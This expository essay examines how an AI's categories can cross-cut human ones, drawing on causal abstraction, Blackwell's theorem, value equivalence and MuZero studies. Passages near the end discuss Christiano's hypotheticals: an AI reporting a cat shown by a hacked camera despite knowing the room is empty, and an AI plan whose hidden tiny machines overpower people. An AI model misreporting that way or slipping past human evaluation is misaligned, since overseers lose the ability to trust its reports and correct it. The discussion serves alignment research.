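Schooltink and Zennaro also merged datasets. They simulated one forest and drew 2,000 samples for one team and 4,000 for the other. They translated both datasets into the coarse variables and estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Data | Divergence from the true distribution |
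|---|---|
| First team alone (2,000 samples) | 0.34 |
| Second team alone (4,000 samples) | 0.77 |
| Both teams together | 0.22 |

The merged estimate is the best, but the larger dataset strangely did worse than the smaller one, even though both come from the same simulated forest. Schooltink and Zennaro mix up the two models' descriptions elsewhere in the paper, so the two separate scores may be swapped as well. If they are, the error falls as the number of samples rises. Either way, the result shows that translation lets researchers pool data they couldn't otherwise combine, but it doesn't test whether the method can reconstruct a relationship that neither team observed.

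A second experiment tries to join two such models into a finer one. Neither team recorded hunters and predators together, so the algorithm fills in each missing value from the two most similar records in the other dataset. It has to compare records by their numbers of deer and squirrels.

This is close to the recipe that treats two variables as unrelated once we know the shared ones, which is false here. In the simulated forest, hunters and predators are independent, and both reduce the number of deer. The algorithm will tend to match records that have few deer because of predators with records that have few deer because of hunters. The merged data would then show a false link between hunters and predators, though it may be weak because berries affect the number of deer much more.

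### When the shared variable itself cross-cuts

In the forest example, one team's categories of deer are finer than the other's, so a translation is easy to find. If the first team instead sorted deer into young and adult, and the second still sorted them into red and fallow, their categories would cross-cut. Both teams could still work out the total number of deer, and an embedding could use that total as the shared variable, but the joint model would then contain neither age nor species.

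We could keep age and species as separate variables and use the counts for each, along with the total, to limit how many deer can have a given combination. If 60 of 100 deer are young and 70 are red, then between 30 and 60 must be both young and red. That range might be precise enough for a hunting quota, but not for protecting young red deer.

The plants are a harder case because each model labels a single plant, so the models share no total. Schooltink and Zennaro's method requires both models to map onto one set of coarser variables. The only variable that both "food, medicine, ornament" and the AI's four groups map onto is their common coarsening, which has a single value, "plant". Both embeddings would be consistent, but the joint model couldn't tell any of the species apart.

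If we instead give the joint model two separate variables, one for the human category and one for the chemical group, each model embeds without loss. But the two models then have no variable in common. Schooltink and Zennaro note that datasets that don't overlap carry no information about how the variables in one depend on those in the other, so we are again left with 33 possible tables.

A partly shared classification does help. Suppose the AI splits {4, 5} into {4} and {5}, so that both models can tell ornaments from other plants. Using this distinction as the shared variable cuts the number of tables that fit the totals from 54 to 4. The remaining tables differ only in how foods and medicines are spread over {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. The method is more useful when the models already share more distinctions, but it can't link categories that have nothing in common.

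To learn how the two classifications relate, somebody has to apply both to the same plants. If the six species turn up at random and equally often, we would need to label about 15 plants on average to see all six combinations. A developer can often do something similar by running an AI on examples that people have already labelled.

This gets much harder for large models. If a person's model has 20 yes/no variables and an AI's has 30, the common refinement could have more than a quadrillion cells, most of which would never appear in any sample. People would have to make assumptions about the combinations they hadn't seen. The comparison is unnecessary if we already have a finer model and know how both classifications group its states, as we do with the list of species.

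## Can both models be related through one underlying system?

Suppose we have a finer model, which we can call the base, and each of its states determines one human category and one AI category. An agent that uses only one set of categories can't tell which base state it is dealing with, and this causes trouble when it wants to act.

### Two summaries of cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood in two main forms. LDL promotes heart disease, and HDL helps to prevent it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who don't know this. The researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower the total. But different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with them give conflicting results.

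Suppose LDL and HDL levels are each 1 (low) or 2 (high), and that people track their sum while an AI tracks LDL minus HDL. The last two columns follow from Spirtes and Scheines's invented figures.

| LDL | HDL | Sum (human) | Difference (AI) | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 48% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +1 | 32% | 80% |
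| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 30% |

The two variables cross-cut. The sum merges the two middle rows and separates the top and bottom rows, while the difference does the opposite. Together they identify every row. The only distinction they share is whether LDL and HDL differ, which is the same as whether the sum is odd.

This is the patchwork kind of cross-cutting, in which no two cells partly overlap, but it still causes a problem here. The AI can't express the goal of keeping total cholesterol low, because a difference of 0 covers both the lowest total and the highest.

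### An instruction with two meanings

Suppose a doctor decides to set a patient's sum to 3. One drug might leave LDL at 1 and HDL at 2, which makes the difference −1 and the risk of heart disease 10 per cent. Another might leave LDL at 2 and HDL at 1, which makes the difference +1 and the risk 80 per cent. The average risk in the population is about 48 per cent, so the same decision could greatly help or seriously harm the patient. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous, because the value of the variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

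They consider four answers to the question of what setting the total to 3 would do. We could give the whole range of possible effects, assign a probability to each way of reaching the total, or admit that we can't tell. We could also give one number, such as 10 per cent, without mentioning the others, but they consider this misleading. A randomized trial of one drug would produce this last answer, because its results wouldn't show that another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. A survey wouldn't help either, because it would find heart disease in about 61 per cent of people whose total is already 3, which isn't the risk under either drug.

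The AI's variable is also ambiguous, but less so. Setting the difference to 0 gives a risk of 40 or 30 per cent, depending on the method used.

Whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on which effect we want to predict. In Spirtes and Scheines's second set of figures, the four risks are 10, 30, 30 and 80 per cent. Setting the sum to 3 now gives a risk of 30 per cent however a doctor does it, while setting the difference to 0 gives either 10 or 80 per cent. But in their example high HDL also raises the risk of another disease from 20 to 90 per cent, so the doctor still can't predict that disease from the sum.

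### When a model is a sound summary of the base

Beckers and Halpern give a general test for whether a coarse model is a causal abstraction of a base model. The test starts with a rule for translating interventions. We list the base states that a base intervention leaves possible and translate each into a coarse state. The intervention has a counterpart if these are exactly the coarse states that some coarse intervention leaves possible.

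For example, setting LDL to 2 leaves two rows of the table, with sums of 3 and 4. No intervention on the sum allows both 3 and 4 but rules out 2, so "set LDL to 2" has no counterpart in the human model. Setting LDL to 2 and HDL to 1 leaves only a sum of 3, so it translates to "set the sum to 3". Apart from doing nothing, only interventions on both levels have a counterpart, and the same is true for the difference.

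The rest of the test is mostly familiar from the voting example. Every coarse state must correspond to a base state, and the two ways of predicting an intervention's effect must agree for every allowed intervention and all outside conditions. The coarse model must also allow exactly the interventions that correspond to allowed ones on the base.

With the first set of figures, a model in which the sum causes heart disease fails this test because two base interventions with different effects both translate to "set the sum to 3".

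The test also requires more than equal risks. Under the same outside conditions, the same patient must have the same outcome whichever way the doctor reaches the total. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) describes the same requirement for aspirin. A study might record only whether people took aspirin, even though some took 300 milligrams and others 400, 500 or 600. Merging the doses is sound if each person would have the same outcome on any of them. Statisticians often assume this when they say a treatment has no different versions.

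Real summaries rarely meet the definition of causal abstraction exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) discuss an attempt to summarize wind and sea temperature across the equatorial Pacific with one coarse variable each. Its designers wanted a given change in the wind variable to have the same effect on the temperature variable no matter how the change was made at individual grid points. One of the temperature states matched the climate pattern El Niño, but the predictions were only approximately right. Beckers and colleagues therefore extend the definition to allow some error.

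### The same idea in category theory

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. It treats a model as a way of answering a set of queries. An abstraction is then a family of translations under which the answers from the base model and the coarse model always agree, which category theorists call a natural transformation. Lorenz and Tull credit Englberger and Dhami with reaching a similar idea independently.

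They distinguish two kinds of abstraction. An upward abstraction maps specific base interventions to coarse ones. For example, it maps both "LDL 1, HDL 2" and "LDL 2, HDL 1" to "sum 3". A downward abstraction maps a general coarse question to a base question. For example, it maps "What happens to the heart if someone sets the sum?" to "What happens if someone sets both levels?" They argue that many familiar definitions are more basically downward, though they are usually written in the upward form.

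They also define a stricter abstraction that matches each coarse mechanism with a combination of base mechanisms, whereas the usual definition matches only the answers to queries. They leave open how often typical examples would satisfy this stricter definition. The formalism describes the human's model and the AI's as two separate abstractions of one base, but it doesn't provide a translation between them.

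### What two sound summaries have in common

If the human's model and the AI's model are both abstractions of one base, they can't contradict each other about any particular case, because both describe the same base state. They must also have a joint model, since the base determines how their variables relate. We couldn't conclude this about models joined without a base.

But passing the test doesn't mean that either model refines the other. One agent's instruction may also leave the other's variable undecided. For example, "set the sum to 3" allows a difference of +1 or −1.

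Suppose the sum and the difference both passed the test for heart disease. The two middle rows of the table would need the same outcome, because the sum merges them, and the top and bottom rows would need the same outcome as each other, because the difference merges them. Heart disease would then depend only on whether the sum is odd. In general, two models can both be sound for an effect only if the effect depends on nothing finer than their common coarsening. If the models cross-cut, each makes some distinctions that don't help predict that effect.

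Useful models that cross-cut each other but describe the same underlying system are therefore likely to summarize it for different effects, as when images are grouped by their horizontal bars or by their vertical bars. If heart disease depended only on the difference, a person who cared about heart disease should adopt the AI's variable, and measuring total cholesterol more carefully would not be a substitute.

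### Translating through the base

A base also gives us a translation map from the AI's states to the human's. We find all the base states that fit the AI's state, and add up the probabilities of those that belong to each human category:

P(human state h | AI state a) = P(base states in both h and a) / P(base states in a)

If the AI reports a difference of +1 or −1, the sum must be 3. If it reports 0, the sum is 2 with probability 48/56, or about 86 per cent, and otherwise 4. Conversely, if the sum is 3, the difference is +1 with probability 32/44, or about 73 per cent.

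These figures depend on how common each base state is. If half the people had high LDL and half had high HDL, independently, a difference of 0 would be equally likely to mean a sum of 2 or 4. The AI's model alone can't provide the probabilities, because it doesn't distinguish the two rows. The translation stays the same in every population only when the AI's model refines the human's.

Interventions change the translation too. Suppose doctors give everyone a drug that raises HDL to 2 and leaves LDL alone. Sixty per cent of people now have a difference of −1. The other 40 per cent have a difference of 0 and a sum of 4. A translator who had learned from untreated people that a difference of 0 usually means a sum of 2 would now be wrong about all of them. Anyone who uses a learned translation to evaluate an AI's plans should therefore worry about plans that change the frequencies the translator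 learned from.

### Christiano's route through the real world

Paul Christiano, who posed the question about trees in the garden, has suggested translating between an AI's model and a person's in much this way. He worried about an easier method that gives bad answers, in which the AI uses its own model to predict what a camera will show, then reports what a person would conclude from the video. If somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat, the AI might know that the room is empty and still report a cat.

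Christiano describes one route between the models as going down from the AI's state to the observations and then to the human's state. He proposed instead treating both models as downstream of an unobserved "real" world. A translator would go up from the AI's state to a set of possible real states, each with a probability, and then down from those to the human's state. A real cat and a hacked camera produce the same video, but they are different states of the real world, so this second route could distinguish them.

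This is the cholesterol calculation, except that nobody has filled in the table. The table would need to list the real states, the probability of each one given the AI's state, and the description a person would give of it. Christiano wrote that this idea and several others he listed with it seemed vaguely plausible, but that he didn't see how to turn any of them into an algorithm. He also suspected that the reasons for expecting a mapping between two sensible models of one world might provide extra structure for finding it.

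### Nobody has the base model

One objection is that we have no finished list of the states of a garden or a human body, let alone of the world. Lorenz and Tull point out that in most of science, the low-level model is an approximation to the truth that researchers can't fully access and usually don't care about. In research on neural networks, by contrast, the low-level model is the network itself, and researchers know every number in it.

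However, the network is a base for the AI's internal variables, while the human's model is about the patient. Two patients with different blood but identical test results would produce the same activity in the network, even though a person who cares about their hearts needs to tell them apart. So complete access to the network gives us a complete base for how the AI processes its inputs, but not for the world that produced them.

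Mathematicians can often prove that some base exists, but such a proof is less helpful than it sounds. Ibeling and Icard study Rubin causal models, which list what would happen to each individual under various treatments. Some of these lists look incoherent. Suppose a man takes aspirin by choice and stays well, but would fall ill if an experimenter made him take aspirin. The list implies that forcing him to do what he was already doing changes the outcome. The list makes sense if he chose 300 milligrams and the experimenter would give him 600. Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin causal model is an abstraction of some finer model with no such incoherence.

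The theorem doesn't identify the true finer model, and finding a base for two models is just as easy. We could write the human's variables and equations next to the AI's, with no connections between them, and keep separate copies of anything that appears in both. Each model is an abstraction of this combined model, because we can recover it by dropping the other's variables. But the combined model would treat the sum and the difference as unrelated, although both come from the same blood, so a base is informative only if it gets the connections right.

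Even without a base, we can sometimes detect that a variable is ambiguous. In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, among people whose sum is 3, about 36 per cent of those with the disease that high HDL causes also have heart disease, compared with about 77 per cent of those without it. A researcher who had never heard of HDL could see from this that people with the same sum differ in something relevant to the heart. With the second set of figures, both rates are 30 per cent, and Spirtes and Scheines's procedure correctly returns 30 per cent as the effect of setting the sum to 3.

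This works because the other disease is a visible trace of HDL, which other cases may lack. They also had no general algorithm for more complicated systems. Still, the example shows that people can check a coarse variable by looking for leftover patterns within its cells, or by reaching the same value in several ways.

### When the maps can be anything

The other main objection is that a shared base proves too little, because a sufficiently flexible map can relate almost any two models. This problem arose when philosophers asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early answers required only a mapping under which the system's changes matched the steps of the computation. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too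 easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction is stricter, because the mapping must also match the effects of interventions, but Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that loose limits on the mapping could still justify too many claims about what a system represents.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this is for neural networks. To test whether a network follows a human-designed algorithm, researchers use an alignment map, a one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's activity as new variables. They choose some of these to stand for a variable in the algorithm, copy their values from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

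Sutter and colleagues prove that, for this type of intervention, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activity.
- Every output is reachable from some activity in each layer.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
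- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains enough information to identify the input. A very contorted map can use that information to assign whatever value the algorithm would have for that input. After the swap, the map can set the activity to a pattern that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

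Flexible maps also succeed in practice. One test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences. For example, if Kristi and Juana find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is "Juana". Flexible maps reached nearly perfect accuracy on models with random, untrained parameters, which can't do the task at all. On a simpler task with a small network, they reached over 80 per cent before any training. But on that task, no map got much above 50 per cent for an algorithm that just copies the first input. Sutter and colleagues think this is because their maps weren't powerful enough.

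### What the objection leaves standing

The assumption that no layer merges two inputs is crucial for cross-cutting models. A network that meets it already refines every human classification of its inputs, because it treats no two of them as the same. The theorem undermines claims about which variables such a network uses, but it doesn't provide a way to recover a distinction that a model has lost. If an AI keeps only the difference between LDL and HDL, no map, however flexible, can recover their sum, because a difference of 0 is compatible with many sums.

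The narrower question of which variables a network uses may still be answerable. One approach is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's coordinates but can't bend them. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy followed the model's actual skill more closely than that of flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so the maps may also have learned part of the task.

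*Parasite Features* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that linearity is enough. It reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable researchers were looking for. More flexible linear maps raise this risk, and in one test a map made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations avoided some of these errors but failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks. The paper recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the causal pathway is real.

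Even a genuine match may not show which part of a network represents which human variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several valid alignments between the same network and the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that two models can match on every corresponding intervention without revealing where in the network each high-level variable is. To locate these variables, researchers need an alignment that assigns a separate block of the network's variables to each human one.

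The most useful reply may be to test whether a map works on new kinds of cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard recommend approaching the problem through generalization and prediction. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps often worked on unseen examples, but failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that captured how the model handles people in a sentence should have worked with new names too. We could test a translation between an AI's categories and a doctor's the same way, by fitting it on patients who take one drug and testing it on patients who take another.

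## What is lost when an AI merges a distinction people value?

The cost of dropping a distinction from an AI's model depends on whether anything people want turns on it.

"Gather food" has no exact counterpart in the AI's model because it gives species 2 and 3 different values. In general, an AI can express a goal exactly only if the goal has the same value for all the states in each of the AI's cells. In symbols, if u(s) is the value that the goal gives to state s and c(s) is the AI's cell for that state, there must be a function v such that

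u(s) = v(c(s)) for every state s

This expressibility condition doesn't depend on human categories, so the AI can also have goals that people have no word for, such as preferring {2, 3} to everything else.

A goal that fails the condition can still lead to the right choices. Suppose food is worth 2, every other plant is worth 1, and a collector takes anything worth more than 0. The AI correctly takes every plant, even though it can't tell which ones are worth more. The merged cells matter only when the basket is too small for all the plants.

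### Eating and extracting

Suppose somebody finds one of the six species at random and can eat it or leave it. Eating pays +1 if the plant is food and −1 otherwise, and leaving it pays 0. Someone who knows only the plant's category should eat it if the payoffs of the species in that category add up to more than zero, with each payoff weighted by the species' probability. The average payoff from a set of categories is therefore

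value = sum over cells of [ max over options of ( sum over states s in the cell of P(s) × payoff(option, s) ) ]

With the human categories, the person eats food plants, leaves the rest, and earns 1/3 on average. With the AI's categories, {1} is safe to eat and {4, 5} and {6} are not. Eating from {2, 3} is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, which on average is no better than leaving the plant, so the person earns only 1/6 on average.

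Now suppose that only species 2 and 3 contain a useful compound. Trying to extract it is worth +1 for those two species and −1 for any other, and declining is worth 0. The AI's categories are ideal for this because {2, 3} is one of them, and the expected value of using them is 1/3. With the human categories it is 0, because food and medicine each contain one species with the compound and one without.

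| Decision | Human categories | AI's categories | Species known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Extracting | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Merging a distinction can make an AI too cautious or too reckless, depending on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for eating the wrong plant were 10, the AI would still earn 1/6, by leaving every plant in {2, 3} and wasting half the food. If the penalty were only 0.5, the AI would do best to eat from {2, 3} and would earn 1/4, but one in three of the plants it ate would be a medicine.

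The AI's category carries more information about the species than the human category does (about 1.92 bits versus 1.58), but it is worth half as much to someone who wants to eat. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that we can't choose between two sources by comparing how much information they carry unless we know how we will use them.

### Blackwell's theorem

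The plants illustrate a general theorem about sources of information. A source gives a signal that depends on the state of the world, perhaps with some randomness. We can derive source A from source B if some procedure, which may include coin tosses, turns B's signals into signals that have the same probabilities as A's in every state.

Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, call one source more informative than another if using it gives at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the probabilities of the states, a list of possible actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. Blackwell's theorem says that one source is more informative than another exactly when we can derive the other from it. If we can't derive either source from the other, each is better for some decision problem.

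One direction is easy to prove, because anyone with the better source can follow the recipe and then act as if they had the worse one. The other direction took longer. The statistician David Blackwell proved it for cases with two possible states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), but left the general question open. S. Sherman and C. Stein then settled it for sources with a finite number of signals, according to Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), which gives a new proof without that restriction.

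When the sources are partitions, one can be derived from another exactly when the second refines the first. Randomizing doesn't help, because an AI that guessed "food" half the time for {2, 3} would sometimes mislabel each species. We can also construct a decision on which the AI does worse. If one of its cells contains two plants from different human categories, we offer a bet that pays +1 for plants in the first one's category and −1 for all others. A person who knows the human category always chooses correctly. The AI has to accept or decline for both plants, so it either loses 1 on the second or misses the gain of 1 on the first.

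Bertschinger and Rauh show that the ranking of two sources doesn't depend on how common the states are, as long as none has zero probability. If species 2 became twice as common, halving its payoffs would give the same decision problem. A rare merged pair therefore still prevents refinement, although merging it lowers the expected payoff only slightly in a decision with ordinary payoffs.

Noisy sources are harder to compare than partitions. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example with three states in which one source does at least as well as another in every decision with two options but does worse in some decision with three. Someone who tested an AI's noisy reports only with yes/no choices could miss this loss. Bertschinger and Rauh also show that two noisy sources may have no least informative source among those at least as informative as both, whereas two partitions always have a coarsest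 common refinement.

The theorem guarantees that an AI with cross-cutting categories will do worse than people at some decision. But it covers every conceivable decision, including many that nobody will ever face, so people may not care about the decision where the AI does worse. It also doesn't establish how much worse the AI will do, which the statistician Lucien Le Cam later found a way to measure.

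### Why training might merge valued distinctions

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, a state abstraction is a function that groups the states of an environment. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of such groupings. The finest, a bisimulation, merges states only if they match in both rewards and later events, while the coarsest merges all states that have the same best action.

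If we reward an AI for extracting the compound, the coarsest grouping is {2, 3} and {1, 4, 5, 6}. This cross-cuts the human categories even though it keeps every distinction that affects the reward. If we reward the AI for eating food instead, the coarsest grouping is {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, which keeps food separate but merges medicine with ornament. A reward for an unusual task is enough to give an AI cross-cutting categories, even without strange senses or an alien physics.

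*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses value loss to measure what is lost when states are grouped. Value loss is the gap between the best possible behaviour and the best behaviour that the grouped states allow. In the paper's example, a system describes a hallway by position along its length and ignores position across its width, which reduces a grid of N by M squares to M states. The value loss is zero if the only aim is to reach the far end. But if wet paint covers the left side of the floor and the reward doesn't account for it, the system has no way to avoid the paint.

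Designers often want a model to leave out distinctions that its task doesn't require. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) holds that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose, not every detail of reality. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, places methods on a spectrum from those that try to reproduce every pixel to those that keep only what the task requires, and notes that systems built for control have moved towards the latter. This approach suits people well if the task includes everything they value, but it provides no reason to keep a distinction that the designers forgot to reward.

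Training a system to predict what it will observe doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kim points out that a state can be good enough to predict observations but still drop distinctions that affect the reward or the choice of action. For example, if species 2 and 3 look the same in every photograph an AI sees, both before and after someone picks them, the AI can predict the photographs perfectly without distinguishing the two species.

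### Models that only need to get the value right

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the most explicit theory of this kind of simplification. Many planning methods repeat a calculation called a Bellman update, which adds the expected immediate reward for an action to the expected discounted value of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same results in this calculation for a chosen set of policies (rules for picking actions) and a chosen set of value functions (which assign a number to every state).

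Suppose an AI tends a plot that holds one species at a time, and can water the plot or leave it dry. One model predicts that watering will produce species 2 nine times in ten and species 3 otherwise, while another predicts the reverse. If the AI's value functions depend only on the chemical group, which species 2 and 3 share, the two models are value equivalent, even though the difference between them would matter a great deal to someone who wants food.

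Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and value functions, until only the true model remains, provided that the system can represent it. Their formula lets us count the numbers left undetermined in the plot. With six species and two actions, the AI has to learn 12 sets of probabilities for what grows next. Each set has five free numbers, making 60 in total. Value functions that depend only on the chemical group fix 36 of them. The other 24 describe how the probability of {2, 3} divides between species 2 and 3, and how that of {4, 5} divides between 4 and 5, in each of the 12 sets.

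Adding one value function for food determines 12 of the remaining numbers, and adding another for medicine determines the rest. An AI trained to serve both chemists and cooks would have to learn the species-by-species model, much as the common refinement of their two classifications is the list of species. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as an advantage of the method, but this example shows that the advantage depends on listing the right tasks.

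### What MuZero keeps

MuZero is a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level. It plans with a learned model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, not what the next screen will look like, so it is a natural place to look for lost distinctions.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared each model's predicted rewards with the true ones. Predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate, but errors grew the further ahead the model predicted, even for the agent's own way of playing. Errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. When they removed the learned habits that guide the system's search, planning failed completely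 on the lander and on Breakout.

MuZero's training therefore didn't produce a truly value-equivalent model. Its model was reliable mainly along the paths the agent usually took. If people asked a system like this to compare its own plan with one they preferred, it might mispredict how much of its training reward their plan would earn, apart from any values that the reward left out.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found a related weakness. The internal states that the model predicts can drift away from the ones it computes when it sees the real position.

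In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. To see what its internal states contain, they also trained a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the internal state. In familiar positions, the decoder reconstructed the stones correctly in Go and Gomoku. It did worse on Atari, where it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and left out the ball in Breakout.

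The missing ball is weak evidence that MuZero had stopped tracking it. The agent with the decoder scored about 359 points at Breakout and a version without one scored about 383, and it's hard to see how either could score that well without tracking the ball's rough position. Guei and colleagues suggest that complex images are harder to learn. A small ball also covers few pixels, so leaving it out probably added little to the decoder's error. The successful reconstructions are hard to interpret too, because training the system to reconstruct the screen may have made it keep details that an ordinary MuZero would drop.

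### Pressure to keep human distinctions

The narrower the reward, the more a system can afford to merge, so training on many goals should push the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps such as "reach this state, then that one". Compared with the best possible agent, its chance of success on each goal falls short by at most a fraction δ. Anyone who can watch such an agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

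|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent either-or goals. The agent's choice of sub-goal indicates which one is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices determine the probability. The agent must therefore contain this information, whatever its internal design.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, which people often care about most. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of an event could be off by about 0.11 if the true probability is one half. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the estimate could be off by about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability itself, so the agent might act as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have such a model at all.

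The theorem also assumes that the agent fully observes the state and can pursue goals about particular states. If we test an AI only on goals such as "obtain a plant from {2, 3}", its success doesn't show that it separates species 2 from species 3. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and shows that less general agents also contain enough information. But competence at a set of goals still doesn't require an AI to keep distinctions that none of those goals depend on.

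A stronger reason to expect AI systems to keep human distinctions is that many of them have to predict what people do. Suppose a system has to predict whether somebody will cook a plant, dose a patient with it or put it in a vase. Its best guess would be right for four of the six plants if it used the AI's four chemical groups, and for all six if it used the human categories. A language model constantly has to make predictions like this because it learns by predicting text that people have written, and so does any system whose reward depends on its dealings with people.

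This pressure is strongest for common distinctions that people notice and act on. If two plants differ only in a slow poison that nobody has discovered, people will treat them alike, so a system can predict what people do without separating the plants. Under this pressure, a system can also learn what people will call a thing instead of what it is. A system that predicts cooks perfectly will predict that they serve a poisonous lookalike as food, but it may have no separate record of whether the plant is nourishing.

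### Absent or merely unused

An AI may fail to act on a distinction for several reasons, which need different remedies. It may never have received the information, as when its camera can't show the difference between species 2 and 3. It may have received the information and dropped it, or kept it but given it no weight in its choices.

The goal fails the expressibility condition only in the first two cases. For example, an AI that records leaf shape as well as the chemical group can express "gather food" even if it never combines the two. People could then state the goal in the AI's terms, perhaps with a long formula, and train the AI to pursue it. If the AI has no such record, better instructions won't help, and developers would have to give it new sensors or train it on tasks where the difference matters.

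A decoder can help to tell the cases apart. If we freeze the AI's internal states and train a decoder to read the species from them, success on new plants shows that the states contain this information, but not that the AI uses it. Failure is harder to interpret, as the Breakout ball suggests, because the decoder may be too weak or its training may have put too little weight on the distinction. Behaviour is also a one-sided test. An AI that treats species 2 and 3 differently must be able to separate them, but one that treats them alike may be able to separate them too.

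Kim describes an ideal system at the opposite extreme from a value-equivalent model. It would track the exact probability of every hidden state, given everything it had seen, so its internal state would be sufficient for any reward that depends on those hidden states. People could then change what they value without losing anything. Real systems only approximate this, leaving out information to save resources.

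### When people lack the distinction

Human categories can also merge distinctions that matter. In the extraction decision, they were no help because they group together plants that differ chemically. That is harmless if the AI does the extracting, but people also have to judge whether an AI's plans are good, and they may miss something that only the AI's categories reveal.

Christiano gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. Translating the plan into the human model leaves the machines out, so people still seem to be in control. But the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are steering the future. If people asked whether they were safe and free to think things through, they might get the wrong answer.

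Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it probably isn't, though he says he is far from certain. His main argument is that events people can't understand are only a problem if they have consequences that people do understand. Suppose the machines slightly alter seemingly random events in people's brains so that people end up choosing to make more paperclips. People can object to that without knowing how the machines work, as long as they learn that the supposedly random events favour paperclips.

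He also argues that people don't need to evaluate everything now. They can aim to stay safe, keep their ability to deliberate, and have the AI preserve as many options as possible. If their deliberation goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide then. He responds to the worry that trouble might take decades to appear by arguing that an AI that causes or could prevent it must be reasoning about the distant consequences in some form, and that people need access to that reasoning instead of to the machines. His argument assumes that people are otherwise competitive with the AI, for instance because comparably able systems work for them.

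To test the argument on the plants, suppose species 2 makes one eater in ten ill years later and species 1 never does. People call both plants food, and if farmers grow them equally, people will observe that 5 per cent of eaters fall ill. Now an AI proposes to grow only species 2. People see this only as more food, so they predict 5 per cent again, but the true figure is 10. Christiano's approach works here because people can ask how many of them will fall ill, and the AI, which separates species 1 from 2, can answer without teaching them any chemistry.

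But the AI can answer only if its model keeps illness as a separate outcome. Suppose it records only how many people visit a clinic, without separating illness from pregnancy. A fall in births could then hide a rise in illness, and the question of whether illness had risen would have no definite answer in the AI's model. The argument still needs the expressibility condition to hold, but for consequences instead of causes. Christiano assumes that there is a sensible map from the AI's states to the human's, so his argument works much better for an AI whose model is finer than ours than for one whose model merges the consequences we care about.

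People also can't count on noticing the consequences themselves. If a supposedly fair coin comes up heads 51 per cent of the time, the excess reaches two standard errors only after 10,000 tosses, and at 50.1 per cent it takes a million. Many important choices happen only once, so people can't gather this kind of evidence about them. People would have to guess which bias to look for, so in practice they would depend on the AI to report what it knows. Christiano treats corrupted observations, such as those from a hacked camera, as a separate and harder problem.

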